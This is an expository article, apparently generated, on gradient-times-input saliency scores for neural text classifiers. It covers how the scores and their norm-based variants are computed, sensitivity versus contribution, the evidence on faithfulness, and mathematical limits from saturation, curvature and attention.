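# Gradient-times-input saliency for neural text classifiers and the evidence on its faithfulness

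## What a token saliency score claims, and what faithfulness means

A neural text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. It computes the label through millions of arithmetic operations on numbers that mean nothing to a reader. Researchers have therefore devised methods that give each word a saliency score, a number meant to measure how much that word mattered for one prediction. Software usually displays the scores as a heat-map of coloured highlights over the text.

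Gradient-times-input is one of the simplest saliency methods. It multiplies the gradient of the classifier's output by the numbers that represent the word. Related methods use the length of the gradient, or of the product, as the score. Researchers adapted gradient scores from image classification to text in the mid-2010s and still use them. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) develops scores of this kind for large language models and uses gradient-times-input as a baseline in its evaluations. The dispute about gradient scores is over their faithfulness, meaning whether a high score marks a word that the classifier actually used.

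### From a sentence to a probability

*Behind the pipeline*, a lesson in Hugging Face's course on language models, follows the sentence "I hate this so much!" through a small public sentiment classifier. The classifier is DistilBERT, a compact version of the language model BERT, further trained on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews.

A tokenizer first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds a marker at each end. The eight tokens here are five words, the exclamation mark and the two markers. The model's first layer looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector of 768 numbers. The next layers, called the encoder, update each vector using the others, so that the vector for "much" depends on "hate". A last layer, the head, turns the result into one unnormalized score per class, called a logit. The logits are 4.17 for "negative" and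 −3.35 for "positive". The softmax function converts them to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the two results, which gives "negative" a probability of 0.9995.

The sentence thus enters the encoder as 8 × 768 = 6,144 numbers. If one of them changes by a tiny amount while the rest stay fixed, the "negative" logit changes slightly. The partial derivative is the ratio of the logit's change to the number's change, as the number's change shrinks towards zero. If it is 0.5, then raising the number by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.005. The gradient is the list of all 6,144 partial derivatives, which a single backward pass through the network computes. The 768 for "hate" are the gradient at that token.

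However, the ratio holds only for small changes to the input, because a network's output is a strongly curved function of its input. Many of the problems with gradient scores arise because removing a word from a sentence is too large a change for the ratio to hold.

### The encoders, attention and LayerNorm

Four kinds of encoder recur in the experiments. A convolutional network (CNN) slides a window of a few tokens along the sentence, computes features for each window and typically keeps the highest value of each feature. It is fast but mostly misses relations between distant words.

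An LSTM processes tokens in order and carries a memory vector from each step to the next. At each step, it computes gates, which are multipliers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new token to add. A bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) runs one LSTM in each direction.

BERT is a transformer that processes all tokens at once through a stack of attention layers, and each token's representation can depend on tokens to its left and right. Its makers trained it to fill in masked words, and users then train it further on a task such as sentiment classification.

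A decoder-only language model, the design behind most chatbots, is also a stack of attention layers, but it learns to predict the next token, and each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) points out that a summary of attention that ignores this restriction may credit tokens that have no causal path to the output.

An attention layer replaces the vector at a position with a weighted average of vectors from the positions it can draw on. A token's attention weight is its vector's share of that average. Since this gives one number per token without extra computation, many people have read attention weights as importance scores. Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue against this reading in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. An attention weight describes one point in the computation, where the vectors may already contain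 information from neighbouring tokens, whereas a gradient covers the whole path from the embeddings to the output.

Transformers apply LayerNorm in every block. It subtracts a vector's mean from each of its numbers and divides the results by the vector's standard deviation, which keeps the numbers in a steady range from layer to layer. Doubling every number in the vector therefore leaves the output practically unchanged.

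### Sensitivity and contribution

As Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a heat-map amounts to a claim that the highlighted tokens were more relevant to the decision than the rest. "Relevant" can mean either sensitivity, where changing the token a little would change the output a lot, or contribution, where the token's presence produced a large part of the model's output.

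Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference between the gradient and gradient times input with a linear model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so an extra dollar would add more to the total if put into the second. If the person has $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, gradient times input attributes $105,000 of the final $115,000 to the first and $10,000 to the second. The rankings differ, but both are right, because the gradient measures the effect of investing another dollar and gradient times input measures how much each existing investment contributed to the total.

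Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe a photograph that a network correctly labels "rooster", in which yellow flowers hide part of the bird. A sensitivity map would highlight the flowers, because changing those pixels to reveal more of the rooster would raise the score, but nobody would call them the reason for the label. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) distinguishes asking what makes an image "more/less a car" from asking what makes it a car. On the contribution reading, a feature counts only if it is present in the input and the model reacts to it, which is why the gradient is multiplied by the input. *FaithSCAN* (2026), which detects false answers in visual question answering, gives nearly the same justification for using gradient-times-input.

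Bastings and Filippova apply the distinction to text. They say gradients measure sensitivity, while gradient-times-input and integrated gradients (a method that averages gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one) measure each word's marginal effect.

Ancona and colleagues state that a contribution is always relative to a baseline, which for gradient-times-input is zero. A zero baseline suits an investment, because investing zero dollars is the same as not investing. It suits text less well, because an embedding of 768 zeros is a point in the embedding space where the model may never have seen a token, rather than a missing word. The product also equals the contribution only if the model is linear between that point and the real embedding. So although gradient-times-input is meant to measure contribution, whether it does so in a given classifier is an empirical question.

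Early work on text treated the two readings as the same. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) scored each embedding dimension by the absolute value of its derivative, and described this score both as the sensitiveness of the decision to that dimension and as how much the dimension contributes to the decision. One of the paper's examples shows how the two can differ. A simple recurrent network, which lacks the LSTM's gates, was given the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". Nearly all the saliency fell on the second clause. But the network classified the full sentence as very negative and the second clause alone as confidently positive, so it must have relied on "I hate the movie", which had low scores. Li and colleagues attribute this to the roughness of first derivatives in a highly nonlinear model. Small changes to the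 later words may well have been what would move the output most, which would also explain the scores, but one example can't show which explanation is correct.

The readings also differ over sign. Samek and colleagues trained a CNN to sort newsgroup posts by topic and examined a post it had correctly classified as medicine. Sensitivity scores and a signed contribution method called layer-wise relevance propagation both picked out "sickness", "body" and "discomfort". Only the signed method showed that "astronaut" and "Shuttle" counted against medicine. A gradient norm is never negative, so a high value doesn't show whether the word counted for or against the label.

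### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg define an explanation's faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, and its plausibility as how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other.

Many film reviews contain a numeric rating. In a blog post titled *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Filippova and Ebert (2022) note that for some sentiment classifiers "7 out of 10" is enough to trigger a positive prediction even after someone has rewritten the rest of the review to be negative. If a heat-map for such a classifier highlighted "moving" and "beautifully acted" in a favourable review, it would be plausible but unfaithful, and it would hide the classifier's reliance on the rating from developers who need to know about it. An unfaithful explanation can do more harm when the reader has power over someone else.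 In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst outcome in that situation, a judgement that Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021) repeat in their survey *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*.

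Asking people whether the highlights look right therefore does not test faithfulness, and neither does measuring whether the highlights help people. To show the second point, Jacovi and Goldberg invent a deliberately fraudulent system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

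Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody has an independent record of a network's "reasoning" to check an explanation against. Jacovi and Goldberg find that existing tests rely on three assumptions. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently must be unfaithful. The second is that a single model reasons similarly when it makes similar decisions on similar inputs, so those decisions should get similar explanations. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Researchers rely on this third assumption when they erase the top-scored words and expect the prediction to change.

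All three assumptions are open to doubt. A classifier that looks only at the rating and another that looks only at the adjectives will agree on every review where the two cues match, even though they use different evidence. Words also do not contribute independently. The meaning of "not bad" depends on the combination and cannot be divided between the two words. Jacovi and Goldberg decline to endorse the independence assumption.

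They also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so someone who looks hard enough will always find an input on which it fails. They ask instead how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. By this standard, a result on an LSTM from 2019 is weak evidence about BERT and even weaker evidence about a large language model from 2026.

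### One token, opposite scores

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows how much token scores can differ between saliency methods by applying several to one SST-2 sentence and one BERT sentiment classifier. The token "eastwood" received the highest score in the sentence from the gradient norm, the lowest from gradient-times-input, and one in the middle from integrated gradients. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on copies of the text with random tokens masked. The paper reports that LIME gave "eastwood" the lowest score, but Filippova and Ebert's blog post about the paper reports a middling one.

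The first two scores come from the same gradient. The norm measures only the gradient's length, so a long gradient that points away from the token's embedding gives a large norm and a strongly negative product. Under the two readings, these scores need not conflict, because small changes to the embedding of "eastwood" might change the output a lot while the name, as it stands, counts against the predicted label.

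That doesn't help a developer who suspects that the classifier relies on names to rate films and wants to know whether this sentence supports the suspicion. The suspicion is reasonable. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used actors' names in film reviews as cues with a known effect on the outcome, and found attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) that pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. For the "eastwood" sentence, though, no one knows how the name affected BERT's prediction, so we can't tell from the disagreement which score was right.

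To get past such disagreements, some researchers derive from a network's equations what its gradient scores must add up to, and others delete the high-scoring tokens and measure how the output changes. A third group plants words in the training data to know in advance which tokens matter. Other studies compare the scores with attention weights, or alter the model or perturb the text to check whether the scores respond as they should.

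## How gradient-times-input and its norm-based variants score a token

Testing a gradient score requires an exact definition, because the gradient at a token is a vector of hundreds of numbers and there are several ways to reduce it to a single number. Papers use the name "gradient times input" for more than one of these ways, so two papers can report different results for what looks like the same method.

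### Origins

Gradient scores for text come from work on images. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) started from a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it near a given image by a linear function whose weights are the gradient. Simonyan et al. therefore ranked pixels by the gradient's absolute value. A colour pixel has three values and so three derivatives, of which they kept the largest in absolute value. They interpreted the result as sensitivity.

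A token's embedding has hundreds of dimensions, while a pixel has only a few colour channels, so the method of reducing the gradient to a single score matters much more for text than for images. Bastings and colleagues credit the dot product of gradient and embedding to Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), who introduced it in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* to pick out the most telling sentences from film reviews that a CNN had classified. Backpropagation gave them a derivative for each embedding dimension, but they wanted one per word, and working it out led them to the dot product. They used its absolute value as the score. They scored sentences with the same formula, because their network also computes an embedding for each sentence.

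To check the extracts, Denil and colleagues trained a second, much simpler classifier on full reviews. It labelled 83.0% of test reviews correctly when given the full text, 82.8% when given at most the top-scored fifth of each review's sentences, and 73.2% when given a random selection of the same size. The result shows that the extracted sentences expressed the review's sentiment, but not that the CNN had relied on them, because a different classifier did the labelling.

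Li and colleagues wrote out the same Taylor expansion for word embeddings in 2015. Its linear term is the gradient multiplied by the embedding, but they used only the gradient's absolute values as their score. For the sentiment sentences, their heat-map has a row for each word and a cell for each embedding dimension, so no word gets a single score. They averaged over dimensions only for a second model, which reproduces its input sentence and has 1,000 dimensions per word.

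The name "gradient\*input" appears in *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016). The paper proposes DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, and evaluates it against gradient\*input. It also gives the usual justification for the product, as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. A caption in the paper credits Simonyan and colleagues with taking the L2 norm over colour channels, but their own paper describes taking the maximum.

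### The computation

All the scores share the same procedure.

1. Run the text through the classifier and store the intermediate values. This is the forward pass.
2. Choose the number to explain, which means choosing a class and either its logit or its probability.
3. Run one backward pass from the chosen number to the embeddings, which gives every token a gradient vector as long as its embedding.
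4. Reduce each token's gradient, with or without its embedding, to one number.

Most users choose the class that the classifier predicted. Li and colleagues instead used the correct class from the dataset, so when the classifier is wrong, their scores describe support for a label it did not predict. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) computed scores for every class in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*.

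Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits to probabilities because a fall in the other classes' logits is enough to raise a class's probability. Bastings and colleagues mention the opposite argument, that only the probability reflects a word's importance for one class relative to the others.

With two classes, it matters less whether the gradient is taken of a logit or of the probability. The probability *p* of the predicted class depends only on the difference between the two logits, and its gradient is *p*(1 − *p*) times the gradient of that difference. This factor is the same for every token in a text, so it doesn't change the tokens' order. For "I hate this so much!", where *p* was 0.9995, the factor is about 0.0005, which makes the scores about 2,000 times smaller. That matters only when comparing scores across texts or colouring several texts on a common scale. Bastings and colleagues,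 whose classifiers have a single logit that a sigmoid function turns into a probability, found that the choice made little difference to gradient norms and gradient-times-input. It did affect integrated gradients, as one would expect, because *p*, and therefore the factor, changes along the path from the baseline.

In a classifier with several logits, a word that raises them all by the same amount gets a high score for each logit, even though it has no effect on any probability. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting, from each weight into the last layer, the average of the corresponding weights over all classes. This leaves the probabilities unchanged and gives such a word a score of zero.

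Denil and colleagues instead took the gradient of the loss, using the opposite of the network's predicted label as the true label. With two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, this gradient is *p* times the gradient of the logit difference. The absolute scores therefore again have the same order, but the factor is close to 1 for a confident prediction instead of close to 0.

### Six scores from one gradient

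Let *x* be a token's embedding, *g* the gradient at that embedding and *d* the number of dimensions. For example, with *d* = 2, "not" might have embedding (1, −2) and gradient (0.5, 0.2), and "good" might have embedding (2, 1) and gradient (0.3, 0.1). Multiplying *x* and *g* element by element gives (0.5, −0.4) for "not" and (0.6, 0.1) for "good".

| Score | Formula | "not" | "good" | Ranked first |
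|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | Σ *gₖxₖ* | 0.10 | 0.70 | good |
| Mean of the product | (1/*d*) Σ *gₖxₖ* | 0.05 | 0.35 | good |
| Product norm | √(Σ (*gₖxₖ*)²) | 0.64 | 0.61 | not |
| Gradient L1 norm | Σ abs(*gₖ*) | 0.70 | 0.40 | not |
| Gradient L2 norm | √(Σ *gₖ*²) | 0.54 | 0.32 | not |
| Signed gradient mean | (1/*d*) Σ *gₖ* | 0.35 | 0.20 | not |

The dot product gives "good" seven times as much importance as "not", but both gradient norms give "not" more importance. The classifier and the sentence are the same in every row.

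The mean of the product is the dot product divided by *d*. Since *d* is the same for every token, the two always produce the same ranking. Atanasova and colleagues found that the mean did badly in their tests, and their results in effect apply to the dot product too. They conjectured that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between tokens, but dividing every score by *d* doesn't change the scores' relative sizes. If information is lost, it is lost when positive and negative terms cancel in the sum.

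In the example, the terms 0.5 and −0.4 for "not" nearly cancel in the dot product, while the product norm squares them first and so keeps both. Geometrically, the dot product is the length of the gradient times the length of the embedding times the cosine of the angle between them. Both embeddings have length √5, and "not" has the longer gradient, but its gradient is at 85 degrees to its embedding, compared with 8 degrees for "good". Near-perpendicular vectors are common in high dimensions, and the cosine between two random directions in 768 dimensions is typically about 0.04. A dot product in BERT may therefore be a small sum of larger terms that mostly cancel, and LayerNorm, which discards a vector's scale, can make the cancellation nearly complete.

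*Jacobian Scopes* proves that the gradient's L2 norm measures the largest change in the output that a small step of fixed length from the token's embedding could cause. For "not", a step of length 0.01 could raise the output by at most about 0.0054. The largest increase comes from a step along the gradient, which may not lead towards the embedding of any real word.

The product norm is harder to interpret because it depends on the axes used to write down the embeddings. Suppose every embedding is rotated in the same way, and an added step rotates them back before the next layer. The classifier's output doesn't change, and because the gradients rotate with the embeddings, neither do the dot products or the gradient L2 norms. But the product norms can change. If the rotation lines up the first axis with the gradient at "not", the product norm for "not" falls from 0.64 to 0.10 and the one for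 "good" rises from 0.61 to 0.70, which puts "good" first. A trained model's axes may not be arbitrary, since training doesn't treat all directions alike, but nothing in the formula justifies preferring them.

The signed gradient mean has an even weaker justification, because it depends on the arbitrary sign of each embedding dimension. Reversing the sign of one dimension throughout the vocabulary, and having the next layer reverse it back, would leave the classifier's predictions and the other five scores unchanged but would change the signed mean.

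### One name, several scores

Readers of this literature need to check each paper's formula, because the method's name doesn't identify it. Bastings and colleagues use "gradient times input" for the dot product. Atanasova and colleagues compute both the mean of the product and its L2 norm under the name InputXGradient. *Jacobian Scopes* defines its "Input × Gradient" baseline for large language models as only the norm of the product, so its results don't directly test the dot product. The paper's own Semantic Scope, which explains the logit of a chosen next token, is the L2 norm of the gradient under a new name.

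"Mean" is also ambiguous, because someone can average either the signed derivatives or their absolute values. In a signed mean, positive and negative derivatives can cancel. The mean of the absolute values is the L1 norm divided by *d*, so it ranks tokens as the L1 norm does. Atanasova and colleagues say only that they average. For the plain gradient, their averages and L2 norms agree almost equally well with the words that human annotators marked. On a BERT classifier for sentence pairs, the agreement is 0.614 for the average and 0.615 for the norm, where 1 is perfect. For the product, the same two reductions give 0.356 and 0.624. A signed average over 768 dimensions would be unlikely to match the norm so closely, so the plain-gradient scores were probably averages of absolute values.

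If so, the ambiguity may have misled later work. Bastings and colleagues say that Pezeshkpour and colleagues cited Atanasova and colleagues to justify using the mean gradient, which Bastings and colleagues take to be the signed mean. Anyone who averages the output of an attribution library also needs to know whether the library has already taken absolute values, because the heat-map does not show this.

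Which reduction does best in tests depends on the model and the test, and deletion tests and planted words provide most of the evidence.

### The dot product as a gradient

Denil and colleagues arrived at the dot product by taking the derivative with respect to the word itself. A word can be represented numerically as a one-hot vector, which has one entry for every word in the vocabulary, with 1 at the word's own entry and 0 everywhere else. Looking up the word's embedding is the same as multiplying the embedding table by this vector, which picks out the word's column.

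Raising entry *j* of the one-hot vector by a tiny amount ε adds ε times the embedding of word *j* to the token's embedding. This changes the output by ε times the dot product of the gradient with that word's embedding, so the derivative for entry *j* is *g* · *wⱼ*, where *wⱼ* is the embedding of word *j*. At the token's own entry, *wⱼ* is *x*, and the derivative is *g* · *x*. The dot product is therefore itself a gradient, taken with respect to the token's one-hot entry instead of its embedding. Sensitivity and contribution are equal at this level because the entry's value is 1.

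The identity holds only if *x* is the embedding from the table. BERT adds a vector for the token's position to that embedding before the first block. The gradient with respect to the table embedding equals the gradient with respect to the sum, but an implementation that takes the dot product with the sum computes a different score.

The other entries of the one-hot gradient can be used to estimate how the output would change if another word stood in the same position. In the example, the entry for "good" at the position of "not" is 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2, so replacing "not" with "good" should raise the output by about 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. Replacing "good" with "not" should lower it by about 0.6. By this measure, the choice of word matters more at the position of "not", even though its dot product is smaller. The two measures can disagree because the dot product compares a word with a zero vector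 rather than with another word.

Shrikumar and colleagues applied gradient\*input to a model whose inputs are one-hot vectors. Their CNN read 200-letter DNA sequences, with four entries per position, and had to detect whether the patterns GATA and CAGATG both occurred. The product at each position is the gradient for the letter that is present. In one correctly classified sequence, these scores missed GATA, while DeepLIFT highlighted both patterns.

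They also point out that scores for one-hot inputs are partly arbitrary. The entries at each position always add up to 1, so adding a constant to all the first-layer weights for a position and subtracting it from the layer's bias leaves the network's output unchanged for every real sequence. The weights do change, however, and so do scores based on them. They recommend shifting the weights so that their average is zero. An all-zero input then has the same effect on the first layer as the average of the four letters, which makes zero a more sensible baseline. A similar correction for text would subtract the vocabulary's average embedding from *x* before multiplying by the gradient.

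### What a sign adds and a norm loses

Shrinking a token's embedding to zero should lower the chosen output if the dot product is positive and raise it if the dot product is negative. In a two-class model, the gradient of the logit difference for one label is the negative of the gradient for the other. Switching the explained label from "positive" to "negative" therefore flips the sign of every signed score but leaves any norm-based heat-map unchanged.

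If a classifier has a single logit for "positive", the words that support a "negative" prediction get negative products, so the user has to reverse the ranking for texts classified as negative. Bastings and colleagues adjusted some of their rankings so that positive scores always meant support for the prediction. The user must also decide where to rank strongly negative tokens. Sorting by the signed score places them last, as with "eastwood" in the SST-2 sentence, which suits a user looking for the reasons behind a prediction. A user looking for every word with a large effect would instead sort by the absolute value, as Denil and colleagues did, which can place these tokens near the top.

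### Merging pieces into words

A tokenizer may split a word into several pieces and give each its own score, but readers want one score per word. For dot products, it makes sense to add the pieces' scores, because the sum is a first-order estimate of the effect of setting all their embeddings to zero together. If two pieces have scores of 0.4 and −0.3, the word gets 0.1. Taking the larger absolute value would give 0.4 and hide that the scores have opposite signs. Taking the mean would give 0.05, which makes the word's score smaller just because the word was split.

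Norms have no equally natural rule for combining a word's pieces. Suppose the two pieces have gradient L2 norms of 0.4 and 0.3. Adding them gives 0.7 and favours words that the tokenizer has cut into many pieces. The mean, 0.35, can understate one important piece among several neutral ones, and the maximum, 0.4, ignores all but one piece. A more principled option is to join the pieces' gradients into one long vector and take its norm, which here is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5. This norm means the same thing as a single token's norm, except that the small step is spread over the whole word.

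The markers that a tokenizer adds at the start and end of a text also receive gradient scores. Leaving them out of a heat-map can hide a large part of the total score, but including them shows readers scores for tokens that aren't in the original text. Bastings and colleagues never masked these markers when they ran LIME.

### Cost

The scores take almost the same amount of compute, since reducing each token's vector to a single number takes very little compared with the forward and backward passes. *Jacobian Scopes* reports one example with a LLaMA-3.2 model on a single graphics card, where the forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass 0.027. The backward pass was quick partly because it skipped the gradients for the model's weights, which are needed only for training.

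Occlusion, the most direct alternative, replaces one token at a time with a baseline and measures how the output changes, which takes one forward pass per token. The idea comes from image classification, where *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered parts of a picture and recorded the effect on the classifier's output. If the baseline is a zero embedding, occlusion measures the change that the dot product estimates.

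LIME needs a forward pass for each randomly masked copy of the text. Bastings and colleagues tried 100, 1,000 and 3,000 copies and saw little improvement beyond 1,000. Integrated gradients needs a forward and a backward pass for each point on the path from the baseline to the input. *Jacobian Scopes* used 20 points. Bastings and colleagues used 100 or 1,000 and mostly saw little difference between the two. With a zero baseline and a single point at the real input, integrated gradients is the same as gradient-times-input.

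Atanasova and colleagues measured how much computation several methods took on a BERT classifier. Occlusion took about 12 times as much as a gradient score on sentence pairs with an average of 27 tokens, and about 120 times as much on film reviews with an average of 835. LIME took about 4 times as much as a gradient score on the sentence pairs but more than 500 times as much on tweets, which are even shorter, so the difference must have depended on something other than length, presumably the number of masked copies. These ratios are more informative than the underlying counts, because the paper gives about 54,000 operations for a gradient score on a sentence pair, which can't be right for a network with 110 million parameters.

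## What mathematical analysis shows about the scores

The dot product of gradient and embedding estimates how far the output would fall if a token's embedding shrank to zero. A network's equations show when this estimate is exact and which parts of a transformer make it inaccurate. The equations also imply that in BERT the dot product can be close to zero for every token in a text, depending on where in the network the software reads the embeddings.

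### Where the dot product is exact

The simplest case is a linear bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order. Its logit is a constant plus the sum of *w* · *x* over all tokens, where *x* is a token's embedding and *w* is a weight vector that all tokens share. The gradient at every token is *w*, so a token's gradient-times-input score is *w* · *x*, which is exactly how much deleting the token lowers the logit.

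The gradient norm can't distinguish between tokens on this classifier because every token has the same gradient. "Superb" and "the" get the same norm even if only "superb" affects the label.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that any method satisfying three axioms, one of which is that the scores add up to the output, must give the same scores as gradient-times-input on a linear model. On a smooth nonlinear model, any such method equals gradient-times-input plus a remainder.

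Some neural networks come close to the linear case. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so for a given text each ReLU is either on or off. If the layers add no constants (biases), then near that text the network only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results. Those weights are the gradient, so the products of gradient and input add up to the logit, a property called conservation. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) sets this out for image classifiers.

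Conservation also follows from how the output scales with the inputs. The sum of all gradient-times-input scores is the rate at which the output changes as all the inputs grow by the same proportion. If every input to a ReLU network without biases grows by 1%, the logit also grows by 1%, so the scores add up to the logit.

Several attribution methods can give the same scores as gradient-times-input on ReLU networks. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that layer-wise relevance propagation reduces to gradient-times-input when all activations are piecewise linear, as ReLU is, and the propagation rule includes the biases in its denominators. Ancona and colleagues proved that DeepLIFT with a zero baseline also gives these scores if the network has no biases. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline does too in such a network, because scaling the inputs down doesn't switch any ReLU on or off, so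 the gradient is constant along the path.

Most classifiers have bias terms. According to *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), the output of a ReLU network with biases equals the sum of the input scores plus a similar score for each bias. The bias scores don't belong to any token, so a heat map over words omits them.

Scores can also be individually wrong even when they add up correctly. For example, if *f* = max(0, *a* − *b*) with *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, then *f* = 1, and the gradient-times-input scores are 3 for *a* and −2 for *b*, which add up to *f*. But setting *a* to zero lowers *f* by only 1, not 3, because the ReLU outputs zero once *a* falls below 2.

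### Saturation and curvature

Suppose a classifier computes *f* = 1 − max(0, 1 − *a* − *b*), where *a* and *b* represent two enthusiastic words and each is 1 if its word is in the review and 0 if it isn't. One of these words raises *f* from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. In a review with both words, small changes to either value leave *f* at 1, so both gradients are zero. Yet deleting both words lowers *f* from 1 to 0.

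The gradient is zero, so all the norms and products computed from it are zero too. Deleting one word at a time also gives each word a score of zero, because the other word keeps *f* at 1. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives each word 0.5, because the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), the paper on integrated gradients, uses a one-input version of this function to argue against plain gradients. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) applies the same example to gradient-times-input, which also gives zero because the gradient is zero. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), a later paper on DeepLIFT, makes the same objection to gradient-times-input. The full-gradient method assigns the missing 1 to a bias, which keeps the total correct but gives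 no information about the words.

A score of zero is correct as a measure of sensitivity, because small changes to the inputs have no effect, but it is wrong as a measure of contribution and can distort the ranking. Suppose the classifier adds 0.1*c* to *f* for a third word, *c*. That word gets a score of 0.1 and ranks first, although the other two words together contribute ten times as much. Saturation inside a network may shrink only some tokens' scores, whereas the factor *p*(1 − *p*) in the gradient of a probability scales them all equally.

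Saturation can also hide evidence against a label. In an example from Shrikumar and colleagues, two inputs of −1 switch off a ReLU and lower the output from 0.5 to 0.1, yet the gradient for both inputs is zero. They warn of a similar problem in LSTMs, whose gates have almost no gradient when they are nearly fully open or closed, even if the inputs that put them in that state matter a great deal.

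When the gradient isn't zero, curvature can still make the estimate inaccurate. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* derives the size of the error for language models. Let *g* be the log-probability of the token to be explained, and let Δ be the difference between the original embeddings and the embeddings after masking some tokens. The first-order estimate of the change in *g* is the gradient times Δ. By Taylor's theorem, its error is exactly

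½ |Δᵀ*H*Δ| ≤ ½ ‖*H*‖ ‖Δ‖²,

where *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, at some point between the two inputs, and ‖*H*‖ is its largest curvature in any direction. The paper takes the gradient at the masked input but notes that an analogous result holds for the gradient at the original. If masking replaces embeddings with zeros, the estimate at the original input is the sum of the masked tokens' dot products.

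A model with one input shows how large the error can be. Suppose its log-probability for "positive" is the logarithm of the sigmoid of *z*, and *z* = 4. Setting *z* to zero lowers the log-probability by 0.675. The gradient at *z* = 4 is only 0.018, so gradient-times-input predicts a fall of 0.072. The error is 0.603, within the bound of 2 that follows from the log-sigmoid's maximum curvature of 0.25. The bound grows with the square of the distance the input moves, so the estimate can be much further off for removing a whole word than for a small change to its embedding.

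The bound gives the largest possible error, which may exceed the actual error in a particular classifier. Computing it requires the maximum curvature between the two inputs, which is hard to find in a large model. The bound also applies only to twice-differentiable functions, so it doesn't cover the ReLU example above, where the curvature is zero everywhere except at the kink.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* also claims that gradient-only estimates must be wrong by some minimum amount wherever all the curvatures exceed a certain size. Curvature can cause large errors, but the proof fails if the curvatures have different signs, because their effects can then cancel. For *g* = ½*a*² − ½*b*², the claimed minimum error for a move from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is 1. But *g* is zero at both points and its gradient at (0, 0) is zero, so the estimate is exact.

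### What the gradient contains in an attention layer

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) derives the gradient for a small attention classifier. The classifier's attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's embedding, but only the query of the marker at the start of the text affects the output. The layer scores each token by taking the dot product of its key with that query and dividing by a constant. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which the layer uses to average the values. Each head's output weights convert its averaged value into a logit, and the classifier averages the logits across heads.

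For a single head, let α be a token's attention weight, *s* its attention score before the softmax, and *u* the logit that the classifier would give if this token received all the attention. The classifier's logit *f* is the average of the tokens' *u*, weighted by α. Theorem 4.1 of the paper then says that the gradient at the token is

α × [*v* + (*u* − *f*) *k*],

where *v* is the direction in embedding space that raises *u* fastest and *k* is the direction that raises *s* fastest. Moving the embedding along *v* changes what the token contributes to the average. Moving it along *k* draws attention to the token from the others, which raises the logit only if the token's *u* is above the average.

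The attention weight multiplies the whole expression, so gradient scores and attention weights are related in this model. But the attention weight doesn't depend on the value and output weights, which determine *v* and *u*. If the output weights cancel a token's value, *u* is zero and the token adds nothing to the weighted sum, however much attention it gets. If *u* is negative, a large attention weight means strong evidence against "positive".

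In one of the paper's sentiment classifier examples, both ways of combining attention weights across heads ranked "popular" the most important word, but no other method did. Every method gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and gradient-times-input showed that it counted against a positive label.

Taking the dot product of the theorem's gradient with the embedding gives

α*u* + α*s*(*u* − *f*).

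The first term is the token's share of the logit. The second estimates how the token affects the distribution of attention. The gradient norm has no equivalent of the first term, since *v* is the same vector for every token in a one-head model. If the term containing *k* is small, the norm ranks tokens by attention weight, regardless of differences in *u*.

A toy model has two tokens whose embeddings are single numbers, 1 and −1. The query is 1, so the attention scores are also 1 and −1. Each token's *u* equals its embedding, and the logit is 0.76.

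| | First token | Second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Dot product | 1.09 | 0.09 | 1.18 |
| Dot product with attention weights held constant | 0.88 | −0.12 | 0.76 |
| Fall in logit if the embedding becomes zero | 1.03 | 0.03 | |
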